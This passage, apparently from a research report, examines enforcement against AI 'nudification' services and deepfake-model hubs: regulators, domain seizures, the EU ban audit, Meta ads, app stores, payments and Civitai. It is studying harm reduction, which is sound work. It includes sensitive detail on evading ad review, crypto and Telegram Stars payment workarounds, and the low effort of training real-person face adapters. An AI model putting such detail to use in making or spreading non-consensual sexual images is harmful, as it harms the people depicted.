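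The following month, eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reported that a service with 50,000 Australian visits a month had withdrawn after such a direction, along with two associated services. This was probably the Argentine service, although eSafety does not name it and had earlier given the Argentine service's figure as nearly 40,000. Visitors could still see the landing pages, but the content was blurred and nobody could log in. Another company promised to comply within three weeks. By eSafety's count, the seven most-used services in Australia had by then either withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

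These steps are quite different from closure. An age check covers only the customer, not the person in the photograph, so an adult can pass it and then digitally undress a colleague or a child. Julie Inman Grant, the head of eSafety, said that age checks were no "silver bullet" but would help keep children from using the services on their peers. Many of the known cases in Australia happened in schools, so this could be a real gain. Age checks do much less for adult victims. The Australian government has said since September 2025 that it intends to ban the services themselves.

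Australia's method seems to have worked because eSafety targeted particular companies, set short deadlines and could threaten to have them removed from search results. It also gave them an easy way to return. Operators may be less willing to cooperate with a regulator that demands proof that the person in the picture consented, because they would lose most of their business.

### Mr Deepfakes closes, and its users post elsewhere

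Mr Deepfakes was a website that hosted sexual deepfakes and a forum for the people who made them. It opened a week after Reddit removed its deepfakes community in February 2018. Ding and colleagues recount that many of the community's members moved to the new site.

Mr Deepfakes closed in 2025, about a week after the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The timing suggests that the law may have deterred the site's operators, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that it caused the closure. The study followed a year of posting on the message board 4chan and two other sites, which it calls Website A and Website B, and found no slowdown in overall activity. All three recorded more posts and contributors in that year than Mr Deepfakes had in its seven years.

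Website A began to grow in March, before Congress passed the Act, while Website B and 4chan grew only afterwards. The study interprets the early growth as users anticipating the law. This is possible, but the early growth could also mean that something else was driving it, such as better and cheaper image models. The study partly addresses this by comparing sections for sexual deepfakes with other sections on the same sites. The deepfake sections grew faster in five of seven comparisons. This makes it unlikely that the sites were simply becoming more popular, but it doesn't separate people who had left Mr Deepfakes from newcomers to deepfakes.

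The results are evidence against the expectation that closing the largest community would shrink the activity, but they are weaker evidence about nudification sites. A forum's regulars have skills, reputations and contacts that they can take elsewhere. A teenager who finds an undressing site through a search has none of these, and may be more likely to give up if the site disappears, but may also find that the next search result works just as well.

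A study of a harassment forum suggests that where users go after a takedown depends on who keeps in touch with them. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) measured activity after internet companies cut off access to Kiwi Farms in 2022. Users shifted to the forum's own Telegram channels, and at some points that autumn the two together carried significantly more messages than the forum had before. A rival forum showed no lasting change, so most of the displaced activity stayed under the same administrators. If this applies to nudification, an operator who keeps a list of customers could bring many of them to a replacement site. An order that binds the operator, like the one against Briver, would then prevent more use than the loss of a web address.

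### The United States seizes domains

In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains, CFAKE and SOCFAKE, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. This was the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A federal judge issued the warrant after finding probable cause that people were using the domains to commit crimes under the Act. Italian police had alerted US authorities, who shared evidence with France. French police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

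The Act makes it a crime to publish a sexual forgery of an identifiable adult without consent if the image is not a matter of public concern and either the publisher intends harm or the image causes it. The two domains published such images, and the Department of Justice does not describe the domains as tools for making them. This law would be harder to use against a nudification site that sends its output privately to one customer, because that site may not have published anything. The seizures therefore set a precedent for closing sites that publish such images, but probably a weaker one for closing sites that generate them.

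Taking control of a domain also only stops visitors from reaching the site through that address. The files remain on the server unless the authorities take that too, and anyone with a copy can put them up elsewhere. The arrest in Nice may therefore matter more than the domain names, if it stopped the person who would have put the files back up.

Even the old address can remain visible in search results, because a search engine answers queries from an index built in advance, which can keep entries for pages that no longer exist. When Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of members of the European Parliament in late September, they found results for 26 members on domains that authorities had seized or otherwise removed. Ten members had results from CFAKE, nearly four months after its seizure, and ten had results from domains that New York State prosecutors had recently seized.

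These entries show only that a search for a politician's name could still return the name of a pornography site, not that the images were still available there. EU data protection law lets people ask for such entries to be removed, but the procedure works one address and one person at a time. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain automatically once authorities have seized it. It's hard to see a good argument against doing this for a site that published only this material, since the results no longer lead to anything lawful.

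### The audit on the first day of the European ban

The finding that nine out of ten sites were still reachable on 2 December 2026 comes from an audit by researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis, which Agora Digitale Transformation published as *The EU banned nudification sites. They're still up and running*. According to NewsIreland.EU, Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. Their role is a reason to examine the method, though anyone with the list of sites can check whether they load.

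The researchers tried to open the ten most-visited nudification sites from Germany and Italy. The web analytics company Similarweb estimates that these sites received more than 38 million visits in October, of which 6.3 million, or about one in six, came from the EU (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*).

To avoid undressing a real person, they then uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated image of a woman to all ten sites. None rejected the image because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. A press release by the Austrian Greens, Grüne (2026), gives five instead of six, but Mantzarlis's own account is the better source. One site had gone by 2 December, so the researchers presumably ran at least some of the tests before then.

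The sites' main precaution was to ask users to confirm, in a checkbox or pop-up warning, that they had consent. Nine of the ten sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, according to the Greens' press release.

For ethical reasons, the test used a picture of a woman who did not exist, so the output was not an intimate image of an identifiable person, which is what the ban covers. In principle, a site could undress invented people but refuse to undress real ones. No site showed any sign of such a check, but a test with an artificial image cannot rule one out. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full insight into how the sites process photographs or legal protection for testers who use real pictures donated for the purpose. This limitation matters less for a site that advertises undressing real people, because its stated purpose normally brings it under the ban.

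The audit also provides rare evidence of which models the sites use. At least two sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label may be wrong, and two sites are too few to generalize about the market, but this is more direct evidence of a link between open weights and commercial nudification than the coincidence in timing that Graphika noticed in 2023. If the label is accurate, anyone could still freely download the two sites' most important component after they were closed.

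### Why the sites stayed up

Of the ten sites, eight operate from outside the EU and two are registered in it or connected to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired. The one site that seemed to have disappeared was governed by Estonian law. This fits the idea that operators within reach of European authorities are more likely to comply, but it's a single site, and nobody has established why it disappeared. For the others, a European authority will have to find an operator abroad before it can deliver an order, let alone collect a fine, as San Francisco has had to do since 2024.

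Some countries were not ready to enforce the ban. Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not appointed an authority to do so, according to the same summary. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Without an authority, a country has nobody to investigate a site or order its withdrawal, although a victim there can still go to court.

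But missing authorities can't be the main explanation for what the audit found. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur has had the role since the summer, as Köver reports, and the sites were just as reachable there. No authority could have investigated a site and ordered its closure by the first morning, so the researchers were measuring voluntary compliance. The operators of nearly all the leading sites had decided they could ignore a possible fine of €35 million.

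Shultz said that the ban was so far working as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". This is a fair description of the first day, but it is too early to judge the ban by it. The Australian services also operated openly until eSafety wrote to them, and the company in Argentina ignored even that. A general rule with a large fine seems to have little effect on such operators until an authority contacts them individually and can credibly threaten their access to customers. A better test of the European ban will come when authorities have had a few months to do that.

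### How much use a closure prevents

If V is the number of visits that a site loses when it closes, and d is the share of those visits that moves elsewhere, then

use prevented = V × (1 − d)

Suppose that a site with a million visits a month closes. The shares in this table are assumptions.

| Share that moves elsewhere | Visits prevented each month |
|---|---|
| 20% | 800,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 |
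| 90% | 100,000 |

The same closure can therefore prevent eight times as much use in one case as in another. For a national block, V includes only visits from that country or region. If all ten sites in the European audit blocked the EU and half of their EU visits moved elsewhere, the ban would prevent about 3.15 million visits a month, which is only about 8% of the sites' worldwide traffic.

Visits are also a poor measure of harm if the people who move are the heaviest users. If 900 of a site's 1,000 customers make one image a month and the other 100 make 20 each, they make 2,900 images a month in total. If the site closes, and all the occasional users give up while all the heavy users move elsewhere, the closure stops 90% of the customers but only 31% of the images. It may still protect many victims, since the 900 occasional users could each have targeted a different person.

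Estimating d requires knowing how much people used a service before it closed and how much of that use went elsewhere. Some of the takedowns so far provide more of this information than others.

| Action | Use before | Same service afterwards | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's suit | 200 million visits in six months to 16 sites | No traffic figures | No figures |
| First Australian withdrawal | About 100,000 visits a month | Blocked, then back with age checks | Nearly 40,000 visits a month to one rival |
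| Closure of Mr Deepfakes | Seven years of posts | None | Posts on three other sites |
| US domain seizures | Hundreds of thousands of items, no visit count | No figures | No figures |
| European ban | 6.3 million EU visits in October to ten sites | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

San Francisco and the US Department of Justice have mainly counted closures. The Mr Deepfakes study has data from before and after the closure, but it measures posts rather than visits, and the other sites grew so much that the growth cannot have come only from the old site's users. The study supports the claim that the total did not fall, but it doesn't give a value for d.

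Australia comes closest for nudification services. The Argentine service's traffic rose sharply in the six months before May 2026, roughly the period after the British company withdrew. If all of its nearly 40,000 monthly visits had come from the British company's former users, 40% of the lost visits would have moved there, and at most 60,000 a month would have been prevented. That share would be smaller if the Argentine service already had some Australian visitors, but eSafety gives no starting figure. The share that moved to all services could be larger, because people may have gone to several others. Once the original services returned, the calculation no longer applied to adults who could pass their age checks.

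A rough comparison over time is also discouraging. The 16 sites that San Francisco sued together averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, while the ten largest sites had more than 38 million in October 2026. The lists differ, the traffic estimates may not be comparable, and the total might have grown even more without the lawsuits. But if the closures had pushed most users out of the market, the leading sites would probably be smaller by now.

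The European ban could allow a much better estimate, because the audit recorded traffic before anyone enforced the ban. Researchers could repeat the count in a few months and include smaller sites, where displaced users would probably go. They could also compare countries whose authorities act early with countries that have not yet appointed an authority. Traffic counts would still leave out anyone who had moved to a chat bot, a private request on a message board, or a model on their own computer.

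## Advertising, app stores, search engines and payment companies

The operators who ignored the European ban on its first morning still need customers and money, which they get through intermediaries such as advertising platforms, app stores, search engines, payment companies and hosts. Most are large firms with known addresses, so an authority that can't find an operator can write to them instead.

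### How people reach the sites

The best traffic figures come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The institute's researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked by hand what each site offered. They found 181 websites where a visitor could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexual image back. Some were undressing sites, and others were face-swap tools or photo editors without adequate safeguards. The researchers generated no images, because they did not want to pay the operators or give them pictures to train on.

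Similarweb estimates that these sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The institute probably added up the totals for each site, in which case someone who visited three sites was counted three times.

The institute also looked at where visitors to the ten largest sites came from. These sites received 161 million visits in the three months from December to February. About 52% were direct, meaning people typed the address, used a bookmark or left no trace of how they had arrived. Unpaid search results brought 25%, links on other websites 16%, social media 3.6% (about 5.8 million visits) and display advertising 2.7%.

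| Platform | Visits to the ten sites in three months | Share of social media visits |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,820,000 | 31% |
| X | 1,300,000 | 23% |
| Reddit | 691,000 | 12% |
| Facebook | 464,000 | 8% |
| Instagram | 391,000 | 7% |
| Telegram | 248,000 | 4% |
| WhatsApp | 109,000 | 2% |
| Discord, VK and TikTok together | 66,000 | 1% |
| Platforms not listed | about 700,000 | 12% |

YouTube and X together sent more than half of these visits. On YouTube, the researchers found videos that promoted particular apps and offered discount codes, although YouTube forbids links to sexually explicit sites. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times in about six months, often with identical text. In *Sexualized images on X*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Marsh describes reporting a post that invited readers to see their neighbours without clothes. X replied that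 the post did not break its rules.

At least 12 of the 181 sites also have affiliate programmes, which pay people a commission for each customer they bring in. One site claims to have paid out more than $2.6 million, at up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

The traffic shares record only the last step before a visit. Someone who sees an advertisement on Instagram and types in the address the next day counts as a direct visitor. Intermediaries may therefore have prompted many of the direct visits, but the data can't show how many.

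Each kind of intermediary sees a different part of the business, which limits what it can detect.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | The advertisement, the page it leads to, the paying account | The advertisement, the account, any link to the site |
| App store | The app, its description, its in-app payments | The listing, the developer's account, the payments |
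| Search engine | The text of the page and the user's query | A place in the results |
| Payment company | The merchant's declared business and its transactions | The merchant's account |
| Host or domain registrar | The site's address and technical records | Service to the site |

### Meta sues an advertiser and the advertisements continue

Meta announced in June 2025, in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps*, that it was suing a Hong Kong company behind a group of undressing apps. Meta had repeatedly removed the company's advertisements, but the company kept finding ways around its ad review. Meta filed the suit in Hong Kong to stop the company from advertising these apps on Meta's platforms, so even a complete win would not shut the apps down.

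Meta said advertisers commonly evade review by using harmless pictures, which a program that looks for nudity will pass, or by registering a new web address as soon as Meta blocks the old one. In response, Meta built software to recognise these advertisements even when they show no nudity, and to find copies of those it had already removed. It also broke up four networks of accounts that were trying to run such advertisements.

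Meta had also begun sharing web addresses with other technology companies through Lantern, a programme in which members of an industry group exchange warnings about child safety. It shared more than 3,800 between late March and the June announcement. This is sensible, since an operator that loses one platform will try the next. But Meta did not say how many of the addresses other companies acted on, and a list of addresses goes out of date quickly when operators keep registering new ones.

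Later audits found that the advertisements had continued. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, an investigation with the American Sunlight Project, counted 4,215 advertisements for 15 services after the announcement. These advertisements reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK. Before publication, the reporters checked Meta's removals and found that an operator whose advertisements Meta had just blocked had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts. EU law requires large platforms to name whoever paid for an advertisement, but some of these advertisers entered names such as "ddd" and "111", and Meta displayed them.

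Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found 11,336 ads for undressing websites since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but people had already seen many. Meta told the reporters that criminals were adapting their tactics to get past moderation, which is surely true of some advertisers. But 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted addresses or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have caught those by checking new ads against a list of known offenders, without better detection technology.

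The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, found that one of Meta's few advertising partners in China had placed about 7,600 advertisements for mobile apps that put women's faces on naked bodies or made sexual videos (Purnell, 2026, *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says*). Only about 40 advertisements in Indicator's sample seemed connected to that partner, so the two counts probably overlap very little.

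In September, San Francisco's City Attorney complained to Meta about advertisements that were themselves illegal. *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026) cited 332 that the Tech Transparency Project found on Facebook and Instagram. Of these, 182 led to apps that the group had verified could undress people or put them into sex videos. The group reported 129 of the advertisements while they were still running. Meta took at least a week to review the reports and replied that 73 of the advertisements broke no rule. In some cases it removed one copy of an advertisement and approved an identical one. Chiu gave Meta 28 days to explain how this had happened and what it would change.

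Meta reviews advertisements before they run and is paid to show them, so it has the opportunity and the duty to refuse. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta could stop these advertisements before they appear but would lose revenue. The audits show that Meta repeatedly failed to apply information it already had, though they can't establish its motive.

### App stores remove the apps they are shown

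Apple and Google both forbid apps that undress people. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of women. It found 64 that could undress the women, 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, with 38 in both. The count includes apps that only put a woman into a bikini, so it is higher than the number that would break the European ban.

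According to the analytics firm AppMagic, people had downloaded these apps 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so they could have received up to $35 million. The download and spending totals don't measure abuse, because many of the apps also make ordinary videos, avatars and face swaps.

After receiving the list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. A follow-up in April used new accounts and seven search terms, and about 40% of the apps that came up could show women nude or scantily clad, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google another seven. The stores had also been running advertisements for such apps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against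 Them* (2026).

In March, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found numerous undressing apps in Apple's and Google's app stores by searching for common terms, but when they searched the same terms in June, they found none. The two companies had evidently acted against apps that advertised themselves as undressing tools.

In July, San Francisco demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, most of them presented as face-swapping tools. TechSpot reports that the city's letters accused both companies of helping to sell illegal deepfake pornography, because they host the apps, handle the in-app payments and keep a share of the money. The payments are important to the accusation because taking a share makes Apple and Google participants in the sale, which is harder to excuse than failing to notice a harmful app.

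Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. It had warned the developers of four others to fix violations or have their apps removed, which leaves one of the eight unaccounted for. A Google spokesperson told Wired that the company takes action against apps that people report for breaking its rules.

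In each of these cases, the stores acted after someone else had tested the apps and given them a list. Screening the words in an app's description will not find a face-swap app that accepts nude bodies, and Daffalla and colleagues had already shown how common those apps are. Another 16 apps in their audit refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Apple and Google could run the same kind of test during app review, using pictures of people who do not exist. They would have to repeat it from time to time, because a developer could change how an app behaves after approval.

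App stores can also make larger companies change their apps by threatening to remove them. During the scandal over Grok in early 2026, Apple required the developers of X and Grok to submit plans for better moderation. Apple rejected Grok's first update as insufficient, warned that it might remove the app, and approved a later version that had substantially improved, according to The Free Press Journal's *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2026). Three US senators had wanted Apple and Google to remove both apps until the abuse stopped, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office.

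Apple also has some influence over websites. Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites reports that undressing services let customers log in through Apple's sign-on system. Apple could withdraw sign-on from a site that has no app in its store, although the site could switch to ordinary passwords.

On 2 December the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request makes a company explain its own checks, but is not a finding that it broke the law. Those explanations would be more useful than another round of removing apps that a journalist has listed.

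YouTube and X together sent 54% of the social media visits in the institute's data. Neither is on the Commission's list of recipients, although YouTube belongs to Google. In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires search engines and social platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. App stores do not have the same duties, and the institute wants the government to extend the Act to them.

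### Search results lead to lists of tools

Search engines sent the ten largest sites 40.3 million visits in three months, about seven times as many as social media. In the institute's tests, the first page of results for a simple search on Google, Bing and Yahoo led to undressing apps. Many of the top results were articles recommending apps or Telegram bots, some of them on unrelated websites, including one about crochet.

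These articles complicate removal. If a search engine drops only the tools, it will still show pages that link to them, and the authors often update their lists when a bot disappears. The search engine would have to drop or demote the lists too, but it couldn't rely on keywords alone because a newspaper's investigation can contain many of the same words. Judging each page by its purpose would probably work, since an article that ranks tools and links to them is easy to tell from one that reports on the harm.

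Six AI chatbots refused to list such apps when the institute's researchers asked, and several explained that the tools were harmful and often illegal. The test covered only one request, so it doesn't show that the chatbots would refuse a rephrased one. Such refusals could matter more if people increasingly ask chatbots for recommendations.

In Australia, the threat of removal from search results was enough, so there is still no example of how delisting affects a large site's traffic. This is unfortunate because search is the largest measured source of visitors that an intermediary controls. If every search engine had dropped the ten sites and half of the search visitors had found another way in, the sites would have lost about 6.7 million visits a month.

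### Payments move to cryptocurrency and Telegram

Most sites give away one to five images and then charge. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found prices of 10 to 50 cents per generation, about $10 to $50 for a bundle of credits, and about $10 to $20 a month for a subscription.

An automated scan of the 181 sites detected Square's name or software on 39, Stripe's on at least 25 and PayPal's on 20. Visa's branding appeared on 19 and Mastercard's on 14. The researchers did not check whether those sites could take such payments, and a site can copy a logo for free to look trustworthy. They found no evidence that the companies knew their services were being used.

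The researchers followed the payment process on 28 of the busier sites and found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The buyer sees a normal card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency. The bank may therefore see a payment to a cryptocurrency business and never learn what was bought. If Mastercard or Visa refused the undressing site as a merchant, these payments would still go through. To stop them, the card companies would have to make the intermediaries check their own customers.

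One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts payment in 12 cryptocurrencies and through "dealers". A customer sends money to a dealer's personal account on a service such as Venmo, Cash App or Revolut, and the dealer forwards it to the site, presumably after taking a share. The operators recruit dealers through a public online form, where they promise earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

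Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram, offer an easier way to pay. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's App Store or Google Play and then spend them on a bot that makes the images. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many of the bots took only Stars or other payments inside the app. So Apple and Google can remove an undressing app from their stores and still process the purchase that pays for an undressing bot. They probably can't tell which Stars will go to such a bot, but Telegram can, because it runs both the currency and the bot platform.

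These workarounds suggest that ordinary payment companies refuse this business, since an operator with a reliable card account would have little need to recruit dealers. But the refusals have not closed the busiest sites. Pressure from payment companies has had a clearer effect on the model hub Civitai, an established company that wanted to keep accepting cards.

The institute suggests that a power in the UK's Online Safety Act to disrupt a service's business could apply to the companies that handle the service's money, but it is unsure whether that includes cryptocurrency firms.

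Hosts and registrars are another possible target because the sites depend on so few of them. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites against attacks, serves about 58% of the 181 sites, and Vercel serves 16%. Namecheap registered the addresses of about 36%. The common software that ties the sites to these companies also lets operators switch providers quickly, so the institute expects that providers would have to act together. Several operators already run groups of sites, so they can send customers to another site if one closes.

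### Which refusals reduce use

None of these audits measured how much people used a service before and after an intermediary refused it. The available evidence is about how easy the services are to find and pay for, and it supports some measures more than others.

The removals from app stores have probably prevented some use. Between March and June, openly labelled apps disappeared from the results for common searches, so a curious teenager who looked only in the store would no longer find one that way. Some people will have gone instead to a website or to a face-swap app with a more innocent name. The April follow-up can't show how many apps replaced those removed in January, because it may have counted apps that were left up in January.

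Meta's measures look weaker. They stopped particular advertisers for a time, and some came back through other accounts. Even refusing all such ads would have little direct effect on the largest sites, since Facebook and Instagram sent them 855,000 of 161 million visits, or about 0.5%. Advertising may matter much more to new, little-known services and to mobile apps, which these figures leave out.

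When payment companies refused to process payments, most of the payments moved elsewhere, although having to use cryptocurrency must put off some customers. Refusals can reduce the income that pays for computing and affiliates, which may shrink a service over time. But they do little to protect the person in a user's first picture, because the first images are free, and they can't stop a classmate who needs only one.

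Total traffic is also inconclusive. The institute's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month last winter, while the ten sites in the European audit had more than 38 million in October. Traffic may have fallen after a year of pressure, but the two totals are not a reliable trend because the institute included face-swap tools and general editors, and its figures cover the weeks when the Grok scandal was drawing attention to the subject.

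### People who need no service

These measures all work on businesses that need customers, but they don't reach people who run a downloaded model at home. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes how people on 4chan and technical forums share guides, download open tools, make the images on their own computers and post them anonymously. It concludes that restrictions by platforms and payment companies hardly affect this activity.

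The institute also found that the Telegram channels and bots it studied linked more often to open-source tools and technology news than to commercial undressing sites. Pressure on the services could therefore push the more determined customers towards running models themselves, and Telegram would make that easier. Most people who want a picture in a few seconds will probably not bother.

We found no count of how many people run these models themselves. The institute recorded 711 posts that mentioned LoRA, but one person can write several posts, and most people who use a model never write about it. Download counts would not settle the question either, because one person can download many files and most uses of an image model are lawful. The services have an estimated 40.1 million monthly visitors, but we can't work out from that what share of all the abuse they account for, and so how much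 would remain if every intermediary refused them.

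## Civitai's ban on models of real people

People who make these images on their own computers still have to get the models from somewhere. Civitai, an image-model hub based in Boise, Idaho, was the main public source of adapters that reproduce a particular person's face. It banned these adapters in May 2025 and deleted tens of thousands of them, but people had already downloaded them millions of times.

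### A rule about pictures on a site for models

Civitai went online in late 2022, a few months after the first release of Stable Diffusion. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), its main novelty was a simple web interface that showed each model with large sample images. Visitors could rate, like and comment on models, as on social media. They could also choose a model by its pictures without knowing how it worked. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month.

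Sexual material gradually came to make up most of the images on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on more than 40 million images from the site for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Civitai's system rated 41% of them as not safe for work in January 2023 and 80% in December 2024.

Civitai allowed adapters of real people but prohibited showing those people in any "mature or suggestive context". Hawkins and colleagues point out that this rule applied to what visitors saw on the site, such as a model's sample images. Someone who uploaded an adapter of an actress could comply by illustrating it with ordinary portraits, whatever the adapter was for. One uploader wrote in the description that the training pictures were sexual and that the results would tend to be too.

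Civitai also hosted adapters for particular sex acts. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes watching online communities combine these with adapters for real people's faces. People downloaded one of each, then made the image on their own machines or on rented ones. Each file complied with Civitai's rules, so a moderator who reviewed uploads one at a time had no reason to reject either.

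Civitai had more control over its own image generator, which ran models for visitors. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that executives at OctoML, which powered the generator, had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies then added safeguards to the generator, but these safeguards did not affect downloaded models.

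Civitai did better with a rule against a whole type of model. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors outright, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models made for that purpose. The company had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing about five to ten such models a month. This record suggests it could have enforced a wider ban earlier. But the researchers identified models by their names, tags and descriptions, and uploaders would have a strong reason to disguise all three.

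### How many models there were

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute listed every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They had first checked that creators almost always used the tag for photorealistic models of identifiable people. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

Researchers found 34,439 models of real people, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. About 80% were LoRA adapters. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its open-weight Flux models, and reached almost 2,400 that December.

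The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of these reproduced the likeness of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is harder to tell how many of the models people wanted to use for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of them "sexy", but tagged only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Civitai's rule gave creators a reason to avoid explicit tags, so the low counts are weak evidence of how people used the files.

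To find out whom the models depicted, the researchers hand-labelled a second sample of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding rarely downloaded ones. Just over 2,000 reproduced identifiable people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197. On Civitai, models of women received 98% of the downloads.

Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making a new model of a real person takes little effort, including 15 minutes of training on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They based this estimate on model descriptions, guidance on Civitai and online tutorials, and did not train a model to check it. Some of the most popular models used about 200 photographs, so the minimum of 20 may not give the best results.

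A fairly small group uploaded most of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one. The most prolific account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such prolific users, which would slow the supply of new models, although even that account had uploaded less than 3% of the total.

Wagner and Cetinic arrived at almost the same number with a different method. They counted adapters flagged on Civitai as depicting a "person of interest" and found 33,804 in January 2025, about 15% of all the adapters on the site. They then used three language models to identify the people and kept the answers on which the models sufficiently agreed, which gave 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method can only identify people with a public record,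 so it would have missed the private individuals whom Maiberg had also found on the site.

### Paying someone to make a model

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer a reward for creating a model or image. Users paid in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

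Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 requests that were publicly available from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA adapter. They combined a language model's labels with a manual check and found 323 requests for real people, of whom 289 were women. The most active 20% of the people who posted these requests posted 56% of them.

Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as sexual, but this figure is probably misleading. Ghosh and colleagues classified each request by its wording and sample pictures because they could not see what the buyer did with the result. A buyer who commissions an adapter with an innocent portrait can use it just as well to make sexual images.

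Across all requests, not only those for real people, rewards averaged $5.30 for ordinary requests and $6.00 for sexual ones, excluding any payments users arranged privately. Few people could have made a living from making models at these prices, but a buyer with no technical skill could commission one for less than a month's subscription to many nudification sites.

Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned the models. Requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues published their study in January 2026. The researchers don't say whether these were new requests or old ones left up.

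An earlier safeguard had also worked unevenly. Civitai put a notice on some requests saying it allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial images of the person. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but only 58% (14 of 24) of the sexual ones.

### Payment companies force the decision

By spring 2025, payment companies were pressing Civitai to change what it hosted. Civitai first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

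These concessions didn't satisfy Civitai's payment processor, which the company has not named. The processor cut the site off, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. From then on, users could not buy Buzz or start new memberships.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), published the day before, banned every model and image of a real person, famous or not, however innocent the content. This included fan art of a film character if it had the actor's face. Uploaders would have access to their own files for a short time before Civitai removed them.

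The company said it had to complete the change that week, calling it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners." It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the EU's AI Act.

The payment companies' demand explains the ban better than either law. The American law covers publishing intimate images and doesn't forbid a model that makes portraits. The EU had not yet added its ban on nudification to the AI Act. Neither law required Civitai to delete fan art within a week. The laws may still have mattered indirectly by making payment companies more nervous about customers like Civitai.

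Civitai gave in, whereas many nudification sites had switched to cryptocurrency. It had investors and a large lawful business to protect, and its users were used to paying by card. But the ban did not bring card payments back to the whole site. In October, Civitai (2025) announced a separate site that accepted cards for non-sexual content, while the main site would remain "freedom-first".

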